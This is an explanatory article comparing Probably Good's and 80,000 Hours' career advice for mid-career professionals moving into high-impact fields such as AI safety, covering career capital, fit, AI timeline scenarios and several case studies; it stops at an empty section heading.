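# Probably Good's advice on mid-career switches into high-impact work such as AI safety

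## What a mid-career switch involves and who advises on it

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do more good. It says in *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) that it aims to help people build careers that are good for them and for the world. It publishes guides, runs a job board and offers one-to-one advising, which it describes in *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* as open to people at all career stages.

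Some people who come to Probably Good are choosing a first job. Others already have a profession, a salary and perhaps a mortgage. Unlike graduates, they can either move into a new field or stay where they are and do more good by giving money, lending their skills to charities or changing what their employer does. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking made the same distinction in an interview with Devon Fritz of the advisory group High Impact Professionals, discussing first people who are willing to change roles and then people who are fixed in one. Fritz thought the first case was very important because so much of what people give to society comes through their working time.

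Three other organisations give similar advice. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people use their careers to work on the problems it ranks as most pressing, and it now concentrates on AI. Successif gives one-to-one guidance to experienced professionals who want to move into technical work on AI risk or into AI policy. High Impact Professionals works with people of any age who already have jobs and want to do as much good as they can with the resources they have. All of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Much of the debate about late switches has taken place on the movement's online forum, the EA Forum.

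### The advisers' vocabulary

Suppose a hospital's 45-year-old finance director has begun to worry about where artificial intelligence is heading. She is a *mid-career professional*, someone with an established field and roughly ten or more years of work experience, though some advisers define the term by experience and others by age. She is considering *high-impact work*, which people choose because they expect it to do unusually much good for others. Running the accounts of a very effective malaria charity would count. She has to pick a *cause area*, a broad problem that a career can address. Global health is one, and Probably Good (2026) has recently published overviews of two more, farmed animal welfare and the upheavals that very capable AI may bring. If she chooses AI, she will probably look at *AI safety*, work to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. This includes both the researcher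 who tests whether a model deceives its users and the person who manages the finances of that researcher's institute.

The finance director brings *career capital*, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, reputation and savings that let a person do more in later jobs. She has twenty years of experience with budgets, an accounting qualification, many contacts among auditors and health officials, and savings. Christians for Impact's *Career Capital* (2024), which draws heavily on Probably Good's article on the subject, lists four components: skills, credentials, connections and savings. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* adds character, since honesty and judgement determine whether colleagues trust a person, and replaces savings with *runway*, the time a person can live on savings while changing jobs. If the finance director has $60,000 and would spend $4,000 of it a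 month, her runway is fifteen months, or twenty if her household can manage on $3,000.

Her accounting is an *adjacent skill*, one she built outside AI safety but that the field needs. Other examples are management, law, security and communications. *Personal fit* is how well she is likely to do in a given role compared with others who might do it; 80,000 Hours uses their average as the benchmark. She might be a very good fit as head of finance at a fast-growing research institute but a bad fit as a machine-learning engineer, however much she cares about the problem.

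*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose the institute hires her, and the runner-up would have done the job nine-tenths as well. Her counterfactual impact is then the remaining tenth of the good she does there, plus whatever good the runner-up goes on to do elsewhere, minus whatever the hospital loses. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* adds that people who are unusually good at a job are also harder to replace. A tenth may be a low guess for a senior post, since 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often much better than the second best. Nobody measures this precisely. Probably Good has the same difficulty with its own results, and asks its clients, among other things, how likely they were to have changed careers without its help.

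### Career capital at 22 and at 45

A graduate has little career capital but decades in which to use whatever they add, while the finance director already has a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours, income usually peaks in a person's forties or fifties, on average at more than double its level at 25. Even in software, where the famous founders are young, people start companies at an average age of 40, and older founders are about twice as likely to succeed. These figures combine people who stayed in one field with people who left it, so they don't show how much of this later-career advantage a person keeps after changing fields.

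That depends on the kind of career capital. Christians for Impact distinguishes flexible career capital, such as mathematical training or a spell at a well-known company, from specialised career capital, such as expertise in synthetic biology for pandemic preparedness. Years in one profession tend to add more of the specialised kind. A participant in the EA Forum thread *20,000/40,000 Hours* said that a pharmacist is more locked in than someone with an MBA. Another example in the thread is someone who has spent years on clean water and hand-washing campaigns in poor countries, and has learned languages and built a good network along the way. That person might do better to move into reducing smoking than to start from nothing in AI or nuclear security, even if a new graduate should choose AI or nuclear security.

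The number of working years left also matters. 80,000 Hours gives a rough calculation for someone who has only five years in which to make a difference. Spending one year to become 30% more productive for the other four is worthwhile, because it yields 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 units of output, compared with 5 from five years of ordinary work. More generally, with *n* working years left, a year out is worthwhile if it raises later output by more than 1/(*n* − 1). A 22-year-old who will work until 65 needs a gain of about 2.4%. The finance director, with twenty years left, needs about 5.3%, which is more than twice as much but still small. However, she has to improve on what she already achieves in hospital finance, and if she enters the new field near the bottom, she may spend several years below that level before she passes it. Skills also grow fastest between about 25 and 35.

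Money and family can also make a switch harder. Fritz, who occasionally takes calls from mid-career people, wrote in a reply to Martyna Tomaszewska's *We need 40,000h or maybe even 20,000h* that finding them a specific job is often hard because their skills are narrow and older people are more likely to need a certain salary or to be unable to move. Tomaszewska, a senior user-experience designer in Poland, would have moved anywhere for the right offer, but for her the obstacle was pay. She turned down a job that paid 25% less because she put the new skills it would teach her at 5–10%, and because she had pledged part of her income to charity and would have had less to donate. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen people with an average of fifteen years' experience called their entry into the field the most complicated career move they had made.

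AI safety organisations hire for many skills besides research. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that 43% of postings on 80,000 Hours' job board were tagged for research, 24.4% for policy, 18.7% for information security, 15–19% for operations depending on the count, 14% for management, 6.9% for outreach, and 1.2% each for law and finance. (One posting can carry several tags.) Two 80,000 Hours articles describe the non-technical options. *AI safety needs more than engineers* recommends communications, policy, operations and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field and building the organisations they need. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) adds founders, executives who have managed thirty people or more, and research managers, who need not be great researchers themselves. Only 43 of the 3,654 postings asked for finance,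 but *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that employers in two surveys had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. The finance director may therefore do better to present herself as someone who can run an organisation than as an accountant.

### The complaint about advice for graduates

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career, based on forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. Some EA Forum members had already worked a good part of those hours when they found the organisation, and they referred to the number in their complaints.

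*20,000/40,000 Hours* opens with a question from someone who had found plenty of advice on building career capital but little on using the capital one already has. The questioner asked what someone should do after putting 70,000 hours into a problem and seeing it solved. Perhaps that person should stay to make sure the solution holds, even if the movement as a whole should turn to something else. The questioner thought 80,000 Hours' own advice on such cases was still a rough outline.

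One participant acknowledged that the area was understudied and said this was because general career advice is harder to write for people with wildly different histories than for 22-year-old Ivy League graduates. Another said that promising graduates can all be given much the same advice, while a mid-career person needs someone to learn the details of their work. This participant suggested that advisers should perhaps steer older people towards earning to give (taking or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate from it) and move on to the next graduate. Someone else was unconvinced, arguing that experienced people have fewer options, which might make it easier to nudge them towards a good one.

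The argument from scale reasonably explains why written guides for experienced people came late. It applies less well to one-to-one advice, which takes a lot of time per person at any age. 80,000 Hours was spending three to four hours on each person it advised in 2020, and almost all of them came from its core audience, which was mostly young.

Tomaszewska discovered effective altruism about two decades into adult life, spent two years looking for a way to turn her career towards it, and settled on earning to give as a "last resort". She accepted that senior people are much harder to advise, but argued that the gains might come sooner because they have higher salaries and some influence at work. She wanted guidance, even on how to earn and give well. One reply pointed out that fewer than 9% of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey said they were over 45. Another rescaled 80,000 Hours'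 advice that it is worth spending up to 800 hours learning how to raise a career's impact by 1%. The figure is 400 hours for someone with half a career left, and for someone with a quarter left it is 200 hours, which is still five working weeks.

One commenter in the thread was puzzled to meet chief operating officers and directors in the movement who had at most three years of work experience. Another guessed that 80,000 Hours had chosen a young audience because young people's plans and views are easier to change, not because young people do most jobs better. If that guess is right, experienced readers can infer very little about their own prospects from the choice of audience.

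### How Probably Good began

In April 2020, Todd (2020) explained in *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)* that the organisation's small team could not offer every service the movement needed, and hoped that others would provide the rest. More than half of its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter one of its priority careers. The larger gaps it listed included people over 35, "and especially over 40", people drawn to global health or factory farming, people outside the English-speaking world, teenagers, and people who wanted to donate or campaign without changing jobs. Even within the core audience, the advisers could speak to only about a fifth of those who applied.

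Omer and Sella Nevo, brothers who had founded Effective Altruism Israel and spent several years giving career advice locally, read the post and got in touch. By then, Omer had co-founded and sold a startup, and Sella ran Google's flood forecasting work. They spent a few months planning, writing and interviewing experts, then announced Probably Good on the EA Forum. EA Forum's *Probably Good* dates the announcement to 6 November 2020.

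Probably Good's founders wanted an adviser that was more open to different causes, for people whom 80,000 Hours' priorities did not suit, and they planned to refer anyone who did fit those priorities to 80,000 Hours. Age was not the main gap they had in mind, and their announcement did not mention it. Their plan covered experienced professionals only indirectly, by promising guidance for people in particular circumstances, such as those who want to do good from inside a large corporation. People argued more about the name than the plan. One commenter thought it suggested a lack of ambition, and a founder replied that he was more worried about readers trusting the advice too much.

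In *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space*, 80,000 Hours, the older organisation, praised Probably Good as similar in mission and style. It said that leaving the field to one or two groups would be like Harvard closing its physics research because MIT had the subject covered. After Probably Good received an expansion grant in late 2024, the Nevos moved to a newly created board and chose their former head of growth as executive director. When asked in May 2026 how it differed from 80,000 Hours and High Impact Professionals, Probably Good said it was broader in the causes it covers, the people it advises and the kinds of help it offers, much the same answer its founders gave in 2020.

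## Probably Good's advice to experienced professionals

Probably Good covers many causes and ranks none of them first, so professionals using its advice have to think about their values before they think about jobs. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, outlines Probably Good's longest text, a career guide for readers of any age. Readers first work out what making an impact means to them, which involves examining their values and motives and comparing global problems. They then judge jobs by how much the problem matters, how much leverage the role gives them and how well the role fits them. The guide also covers career capital.

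Little of Probably Good's advice is specific to people with long careers. The most directly relevant piece is a short post on overqualification from January 2026. The job-hunting series announced in *New guides on how to (actually) get a job* is for people making a career pivot as well as those starting out. The rest is general, though much of it applies to someone with fifteen years of experience.

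### Choosing a cause when unsure about AI

In 2022 Probably Good described its aim as helping people do the most good they can with their careers, given their values, personal circumstances and motivations. Whether a path is promising then depends partly on moral assumptions, such as how much a farmed chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and factual ones, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive. Two people with the same skills can therefore reasonably end up in different fields.

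In February 2026, Probably Good called farmed animal welfare one of the most important cause areas. In May, it wrote that AI systems at least as intelligent as people could very plausibly arrive within ten years. Drawing on research by Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, it described several dangers beyond the familiar ones of AI safety. AI might speed up science so much that engineered pathogens arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Small groups might use AI to entrench their power, people might come to rely on it to decide what to believe, and the systems might be sentient. Probably Good compared ordinary technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where most are helpful and a few are very dangerous, and advanced AI to tipping out the whole urn at once. It did not tell readers to prioritize these problems over farmed animal welfare.

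A professional who is unsure about AI risk can factor that doubt into her comparison of jobs. Suppose she thinks a job at an AI safety institute would do five times as much good as a job at a malaria charity if the danger from AI is serious, and no good if it isn't. The AI job has the higher expected value if she puts the chance of serious danger above one in five. If she would be only half as effective at the institute because all her experience is in health, the chance has to be above two in five. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very rough, but they show which of her beliefs the decision depends on.

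### Fit and overqualification

Many people have told Probably Good that employers seem to reject them for being overqualified. Probably Good suggests treating this as poor fit with a particular role. A hiring manager may suspect that someone who has led teams for years is out of practice at hands-on work, will get bored and leave within months, or will want more money than the organisation can pay. Applicants can address these worries in the cover letter. Someone who went into management and misses hands-on work should say so. Applicants should also put their most relevant experience first, even if something else on the CV is more impressive. For an operations job, for example, a PhD usually matters less than experience running operations.

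Probably Good had already given more general advice on fit in November 2025. It imagined a startup hiring a junior operations assistant, with two applicants: a recent graduate who did well in a three-month internship at a similar company, and a director with twenty years at large corporations. The director is more accomplished but the weaker candidate, because it is unclear whether they would want the work or stay in it. Probably Good advises applicants to show that they can do the job, would suit the team and want this job in particular. It estimates that applicants have about five seconds to get a hiring manager's attention and about two minutes to earn a place in the next round.

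Probably Good tells people changing fields to say briefly why they are moving and how their background would help, and to admit what they don't know while giving examples of similar things they have learned before. It suggests raising anything in an application that will obviously worry the employer right away, because a rejected applicant gets no chance to explain later. It advises against applying for jobs with a firm requirement they can't meet, such as the right to work in a country.

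Probably Good also warns against relying on sending many applications, since hopeless ones will fail no matter how many a person sends. In an invented example where results are independent, thirty applications with a 3% chance each give a 60% chance of at least one offer, while ten careful ones with a 10% chance each give 65%. Probably Good recommends reviewing progress after, say, thirty applications or fifty hours of work. Someone who never gets past the first stage should change their application materials, try other kinds of role or build up their skills, while someone who keeps failing work tests should practise those.

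Fit matters to the applicant too. In an interview with Probably Good, Matthew Coleman, who runs the donation-matching platform Giving Multiplier, suggested asking whether you would want to do a job's actual tasks on a random Tuesday in February. This is a good question for a senior manager considering a charity with eight staff, where there may be nobody to delegate to.

Career changers often lack experience in the new field. In February 2026 Probably Good gave advice on this problem to people applying for entry-level jobs, and most of it also applies to career changers. It said that employers often treat their listed requirements as a wish list, and that people can show their skills through volunteering, fellowships, courses or their own projects. It also helps to know someone at the organisation. One reader doubted that requirements are so flexible, noting that the bank Capital One says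 it won't select people who lack the basic qualifications. The reader asked for data on how often employers make exceptions, but nobody supplied any. An applicant who doesn't meet a requirement might therefore ask the employer whether it is flexible before spending time on an application.

### The July 2025 question session

In July 2025 the EA Forum invited advisers to answer readers' questions in a thread called *AMA* ("ask me anything"). They came from Probably Good, 80,000 Hours, Successif and Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal charities. According to *Career Conversations highlights and retrospective*, advisers answered 45 questions, but the organiser had little idea how much the week had influenced anyone's career.

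One question came from Heather, a 52-year-old veterinary specialist with 25 years' experience who had been through burnout and wanted to see the end of factory farming. She earned about $400,000 a year from roughly twenty hours of consulting a week and gave away about $40,000. She asked whether any amount of giving would justify carrying on as she was, instead of training to start or join a charity. Tom Rowlands, a senior adviser at Probably Good, replied that he couldn't give a fixed number, and that charities would disagree about whether they needed her skills or her money more. But he was willing to bet that founding an effective organisation against factory farming would do more good than her donations, "perhaps significantly so". He added that it would also be more stressful, and that if donating suited her best, he supported that. As a smaller step, he suggested joining the boards of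 animal charities.

Another reply in the *AMA* advised Heather to keep consulting and donating until another hour of consulting, or another donated dollar, does less good than an hour of direct work she could sustain. It cited an estimate that each US dollar spent on cage-free campaigns affects between 9 and 120 chicken-years of life. At that rate, her $40,000 would affect between 360,000 and 4.8 million chicken-years annually. This rule is sound, but it can't settle her question when the range is that wide. The reply also noted that few board-certified vets sit on committees for farm-animal welfare standards, and that she could join a committee and keep donating.

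Another reader, Gabrielle, asked about leaving a job for something with more impact. Rowlands thought that people who have decided to leave should usually stay until they have found the next job. That way they keep their income, can be choosy and are in a stronger position to negotiate pay. In the meantime, a manager may be able to improve the current role, and good references are worth protecting. He acknowledged that some people do better to leave first so that they have time to think, learn or rest.

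Rowlands has been more cautious about how quickly experienced people can move into AI safety, but he was speaking for himself while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, so this isn't Probably Good's position. His example was someone from quantitative finance or venture capital who would make a good grantmaker. That person would still need to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies for making AI safe, and who funds what, which can take much longer than learning the main concepts.

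Successif's advisers answered several of the questions about AI. Tania had led operations and projects in banking and design for more than fifteen years and was struggling to get into high-impact organisations. Moneer of Successif told her in the *AMA* that operations and strategy jobs seem open to outsiders. Small organisations may expect more knowledge of the cause because each person does many jobs, while larger ones tend to have specialised posts. Moneer had made a mid-career move into AI safety and found that getting to know people in the field mattered more at first than expertise.

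80,000 Hours told an IT infrastructure specialist who had spent much of a long career in banks to look first for the best opportunities to do good, and only then to narrow them down to those that suited his skills. Rowlands, by contrast, started from Heather's skills and what she could tolerate. But Heather's cause was already settled, so the two answers don't prove that the organisations would have advised the same person differently.

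A mid-career policy professional, already in a job they thought fairly high-impact, asked whether to apply for AI policy roles before having firm views on what good AI policy would be. An adviser, whom the thread doesn't identify, said yes, because nobody is sure what the best policy is and applying is a way to get feedback. However, some employers make rejected applicants wait six to twelve months before reapplying.

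### Advising, the job board and reported growth

Probably Good relaunched its one-to-one advising in April 2025, after 80,000 Hours advised it on the design. Applicants range from people with a definite plan to those only beginning to look. In November, Probably Good announced in *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* that its advising capacity had roughly doubled. A client commented that the advice had been unusually thorough and tailored. In 2021, Probably Good thought the vast majority of people should meet 80,000 Hours first. By 2025, when someone asked which organization to approach for advising, it recommended applying to both.

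The job board listed more than 1,200 roles in January 2026 and more than 1,600 by the end of May. Users can filter it by cause, location and type of role, and get an email when a suitable role appears. Someone with a full-time job could search this way for a year without much effort.

In May 2026 Probably Good reported on its work over roughly the previous year and a half. It said it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five in that earlier period. More than 190 people had changed their career plans, and more than 380 had taken some useful step such as volunteering, donating or learning a skill. Its advisers had held over 500 calls, and job-board users were clicking on roles more than 150,000 times a year. It had also tried headhunting and group workshops, but paused both to concentrate on advising.

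Clicks and calls measure how much people use Probably Good's services. The 85 career moves are a better measure of impact, but Probably Good says its method for estimating how many would have happened anyway is very much a work in progress. It didn't report how many of the 85 were mid-career moves, so experienced professionals can't infer much about their own chances from the figure.

### From other professions into nonprofit work

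Probably Good also publishes interviews with people who have changed careers. Bell Arden worked in construction engineering for several years, spent five years travelling by bicycle in sub-Saharan Africa, and now runs the operations team at The Future Society, a nonprofit that works to improve AI governance. Bal Dhital left clinical medicine and became a programme manager at the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that tries to end the use of lead paint. Arden's case shows that a person can reach a senior operations post in AI governance without a background in AI, even after a long break. But Probably Good chooses interviewees who have already made such a move, so the interviews don't show how many others tried and failed.

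Suppose a hospital operations manager with 15 years' experience handles staffing, purchasing and incident reporting for several wards. He wants to prevent as many deaths as he can, but he puts the chance of serious danger from AI at only 15%. He thinks an AI safety job would be five times as valuable as a global health job if the danger is real, and worthless if it isn't. Global health then has the higher expected value, by 1 to 0.75, but the gap is small enough that a few weeks of reading could reverse it. He can start looking for jobs before he decides, because both fields need people who can run an organisation.

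He finds three openings: head of operations at a growing AI safety institute, programme manager at a charity working on lead poisoning, and operations assistant at a small AI policy group. The assistant job would be the easiest to do, but it may be the hardest for him to get because of the concerns about overqualification that Probably Good describes. The institute job has more leverage, and according to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, few senior candidates have both the right management experience and enough knowledge of AI safety. He has the experience but needs to know more about AI safety, so he keeps his hospital job while he takes an evening course and volunteers to sort out a small AI nonprofit's purchasing.

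His cover letter to the institute leaves out most of his hospital career. In it, he describes how he set up an incident-reporting system that staff actually used, explains why he wants to work on AI despite his doubts, and says that he is new to the subject. He applies to the lead charity as well. If he has no interviews after thirty applications, he changes the letter or the kind of job he applies for. If he gets an offer, he asks before resigning what he would be doing on that Tuesday in February. If he doesn't find a job, he can join a charity's board, as Rowlands suggested to Heather.

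### Whether this gives enough direction

The hospital manager might complain that Probably Good still hasn't told him whether to work on AI or lead poisoning. He has a demanding job and little time to study the question, and he may have gone to an adviser because he wanted an expert's answer.

When a reader asked in 2023 how it differed from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good replied that this kind of career advice is so large and important a field that several teams should try different approaches. It was also glad to advise people who want to do good but know little about effective altruism. These people may not share the assumptions behind a ranking made within the movement. In 2026, Probably Good added that some of its clients want a broad view across causes, including ones that other advisers neglect, and that it may then refer them to a specialist.

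These are good reasons for a broad adviser to exist, but they don't show that every professional should use one. Someone who is convinced that AI is the most important problem has little to gain from comparing causes again and could go straight to Successif or 80,000 Hours. The hospital manager is not convinced, and a ranking would help him only if he trusted the judgements behind it. If Rowlands's answer to Heather is typical, he can also get an adviser's personal opinion by asking for it.

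## 80,000 Hours' advice to experienced professionals

80,000 Hours does rank causes and puts AI first. It would probably encourage the hospital manager to take the job at the AI safety institute if he could get it. Its advice on how long to prepare before trying to have an impact predates its current focus on AI and applies to any cause.

### The three career stages

80,000 Hours divides a career into three stages. In the older version, which it described in *3 key career stages* and stopped updating in 2023, people explore possible paths at 18 to 24, build career capital for one of them at 25 to 35, and from 36 "deploy" it on the most pressing problems. When someone with about 40,000 working hours left asked for advice in 2023, Hoskin and colleagues replied in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team* that mid-career people were entering the last stage and should pick a problem, find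 a cost-effective way of solving it that fits their skills, and avoid doing harm. The team also pointed to 392 mid-level and senior vacancies on the job board.

Under this model, the finance director should stop collecting credentials and start using what she has, but the ages in it are for someone who has stayed in one field. 80,000 Hours said that a 40-year-old making a dramatic change might go back to exploring for several years. Its current guide puts the start of deployment at about 34 and shortens the return to exploration to one or two years. In *Making your plan and putting it into action*, the guide adds that people who switch fields may need to build career capital again. The finance director is ready to deploy her management skills but has only begun to learn about AI safety.

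The guide recommends writing down a plan A, a nearby plan B and a temporary fallback called plan Z, then reviewing them after 6 to 24 months. For someone who works in hospital finance, plan A might be to run operations at an AI safety institute and plan B to do the same at a biosecurity charity. Plan Z would be to return to hospital finance. She should check that this is realistic before she resigns, especially if her family depends on her salary.

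Experienced professionals can go back to building career capital without returning to university. 80,000 Hours often meets people with long work experience who think they need a policy degree to work in the field. It tells them that several months of well-chosen reading and networking are usually enough to start applying for jobs and fellowships. For example, it cites Rashida Polk, who had been a nurse for eight years when she joined a fellowship for people moving into technology policy. In under two years, she was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19.

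### The engineer starting a PhD

In February 2025 a software engineer close to 50, with more than 20 years' experience and a few research publications, wrote to 80,000 Hours. The engineer was starting a PhD in computer science and asked whether to continue it, switch to a PhD on something like AI, apply for research engineering jobs, or leave global problems to the next generation.

Sudhanshu Kasewa, an adviser, replied in 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* that he would "pretty much never" tell someone to leave it to others, because there might not be many others and organisations kept telling 80,000 Hours that they wanted experienced people in key roles. He advised the engineer to try working directly on the most important problem first, unless there was already evidence of a missing skill. If that problem was AI risk, as Kasewa believed, the engineer could run safety experiments, work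 on security for powerful models or build tools for a nonprofit. Trying these would probably take less time than a multi-year PhD, and the engineer could carry on with the PhD if nothing came of them.

This is good advice for someone who already has a skill that AI safety organisations hire for. It would help less for someone whose skill has no obvious use there. For example, a pharmacist who wrote in with the same question could not try out pharmacy work at an AI safety group.

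### The turn towards AI

Two months later, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it called this a bet that might not pay off. It thought most of the very best careers now involved AI, but still didn't think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. It named Probably Good among the organisations that would keep covering other causes.

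In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. It kept the junior ones because a graduate can learn habits such as careful expected-value reasoning at a malaria charity and bring them to AI later. A senior person who joins the same charity is already at the stage of applying their skills, and 80,000 Hours thinks they would have significantly more impact in a job focused on AI.

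One objection is that some people fit other causes better. 80,000 Hours replied that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. That is roughly true of the hospital manager but much less true of Heather, whose veterinary expertise is more useful to an animal charity than to an AI institute.

### Todd's three scenarios

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, explained how career stage affects timing in a May 2026 interview on 80,000 Hours' podcast. He described three ways AI might develop:

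- **Fast:** AI companies build a system that can do AI research within a couple of years. It speeds up further progress, and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030.
- **Slower:** Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- **Plateau:** Current methods run out or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

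A longer wait gives people more time to explore and build career capital. Todd thought most young people should not act as if the fast scenario were certain, though some people argue for this because the world would be least prepared for that scenario and each person's work would count for more. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a graduate may do better to prepare for the slower scenario and risk being too late. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so Todd thought they could focus much more on the fast scenario.

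He argued that waiting to act is worthwhile only as long as a person's ability to help grows by a larger percentage each year than the value of help falls. Suppose the value of help falls by 15% a year. A graduate whose ability grows by 30% a year gains from another year of preparation, because 1.30 × 0.85 is about 1.11. If the finance director's ability grows by only 5%, she loses about a tenth by waiting, because 1.05 × 0.85 is about 0.89.

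The 5% figure is the weak point in Todd's argument. It may be right for hospital finance, but she is new to AI safety, and a few months of study could make her far more useful there. His argument gives her a good reason to keep her preparation short, but not to skip it.

She might also worry that AI will soon do the job she is moving into. Todd expects many organisations to employ fewer junior staff and slightly more managers, each overseeing many AI agents. He thinks the parts of a job that AI can't yet do become more valuable, until AI can do nearly everything. If he is right, experienced managers have less to fear from AI in the next few years than graduates do.

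### Entering the field within months

Todd said that people without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy jobs in a couple of months, though he acknowledged that it isn't easy. He advised them to start with a crash course in the main problems, forecasts and organisations, using 80,000 Hours' reading list or an online AI safety course from BlueDot Impact. Next they choose a broad way of contributing and talk to as many people in the field as they can. Todd suggested asking these people how to be in the best position for a particular job in three months. Then they apply for jobs and fellowships and, if time allows, do a project that shows employers real work.

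Someone who gets no offers can spend one or two years learning a useful skill elsewhere, for instance in a startup, in government or in another cause. They can also stay in their current job, where Todd said they could help by donating, by explaining the risks and correcting misconceptions, or by building political support for a pause in AI development. He thought that people who consider AI the most pressing problem should usually donate to it, too. His example was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which had told him it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Todd still thought that people able to change career would do more good by doing so, and Rowlands took much the same view when he advised Heather.

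### Why AI safety organisations want seasoned managers

80,000 Hours expects AI safety organisations to grow quickly, because some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on the problem in the coming years. One nonprofit plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes the people such an organisation needs, including chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. A good hire in one of these roles raises a whole team's output. For example, a chief of staff who takes over a hiring round frees the chief executive to make decisions nobody else can make. The best candidates have run operations while a staff grew from a handful to 30, or from 30 to 100. A finance director at a large, stable hospital would have to show that she had built something there.

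The field trains few people for this work. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

Managers nonetheless find it hard to show employers that they are good at their work. Unlike a paper that a researcher can send to an employer, a manager's best decisions are usually invisible from outside, and it is hard to practise making strategic decisions about AI safety without already working in the field. Employers therefore rely heavily on referrals and on meeting people at conferences, which experienced candidates with families and demanding jobs have less time to attend.

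Employers also want what they call "context", an understanding of AI safety and of the organisation's priorities. A chief operating officer who expects ordinary growth will write a different budget from one who expects AI to transform the world within a few years. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, employers often turn down experienced applicants early for lacking context, even when the job matches their background. One expert would accept several years' less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on such questions. Many organisations promote junior staff into senior posts for the same reason.

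This suggests that the job board's claim that fit doesn't depend on cause is too strong, at least for senior roles. It also makes unfilled posts weak evidence that a typical manager will be hired, since employers may be waiting for a rare candidate. 80,000 Hours suggests writing publicly about AI safety, because several hiring managers find it easier to advance candidates who have done so. It also recommends part-time consulting, which lets both sides try working together at low risk. More narrowly defined jobs, such as building an HR or IT system, usually require less context.

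### Three people who made the move

80,000 Hours interviewed three people for *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*. One of them, Renn, had spent more than ten years in communications for the Red Cross and the United Nations, working on crises such as COVID and the war in Ukraine. She now leads communications at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. She was adaptable and had experience explaining danger to the public, but she had to learn what AI safety organisations wanted, mostly by talking to their staff. Her search took five to six months, during which she also did contract work for an AI research lab. Her 80,000 Hours adviser introduced her to SaferAI's chief of staff, and she had the job within a few weeks.

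Cameron had managed data products for banks for about ten years. They decided to switch in August 2023 and, after about 20 applications, started in January 2025 as a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Cameron had a new baby, wouldn't leave London and wanted a permanent job. They took a BlueDot course in technical AI safety and realised while doing their project that their technical skills were too rusty for research. Their experience of managing people and projects was much more useful, and they now manage research at the UK AI Security Institute.

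Nathan was senior but had less than ten years' experience. He had worked in quantitative investing for five years and was the main manager of $20 billion in funds. He had believed AI safety was important since about 2018 but only considered moving into the field after ChatGPT appeared. He learned about it from books, a BlueDot course and conversations, and looked for jobs in 2024 while studying for an MBA and a master's in computer science. Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally, hired him through a general-interest form, and he is now its head of finance. He thinks his broad business skills and patience with unglamorous work are valuable in a field full of researchers.

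Renn came closest to Todd's timetable, but she still took about twice the three months he said were possible. 80,000 Hours chose all three people because they had succeeded, so their stories can't show what share of experienced applicants get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports difficulties that suggest Cameron's long search was not unusual.

### Where 80,000 Hours and Probably Good differ

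| | Probably Good | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cause | Readers choose, using their own values and beliefs | AI comes first, along with problems that AI could make worse |
| Urgency | Advanced AI may come within ten years, but other causes remain good choices | Experienced people should move into AI work soon |
| Target reader | Anyone who wants a career that does good | People willing to work on AI, with senior managers in particular demand |
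| Uncertainty | Readers weigh their own doubts about causes | 80,000 Hours weighs the scenarios and acts on its best guess |
| If no switch is possible | Donate, join a charity's board or improve the current job | Donate to AI work, spread ideas or build political support |

The two organisations agree on much of the practical advice, such as talking to people in the field and reviewing a plan that isn't working. They disagree mainly about who should judge how much AI matters. Probably Good would help the hospital manager think through his 15% estimate of serious danger from AI, while 80,000 Hours would tell him the estimate is too low.

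80,000 Hours has not been entirely consistent about its estimate. Todd treated a plateau as worth planning for, but two months later the organisation's job board manager called it very unlikely. Since early 2026, 80,000 Hours has thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but has given neither period more than a 50% chance. An experienced person who accepts those figures has reason to hurry but still has time for a search as long as Cameron's.

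80,000 Hours' *Summary* of its guide recommends that people who can't change jobs donate or help others work on the most important problems. Probably Good gives similar advice but doesn't direct donations towards AI.

80,000 Hours accepts that it could be wrong about AI, and its job board now links to Probably Good's. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours board, recommends his own board to people who want the best opportunities given that transformative AI may come within years. He thinks people who are undecided about this will find more variety elsewhere, so the hospital manager would benefit from using both.

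## The case for staying in place and the evidence on late switches

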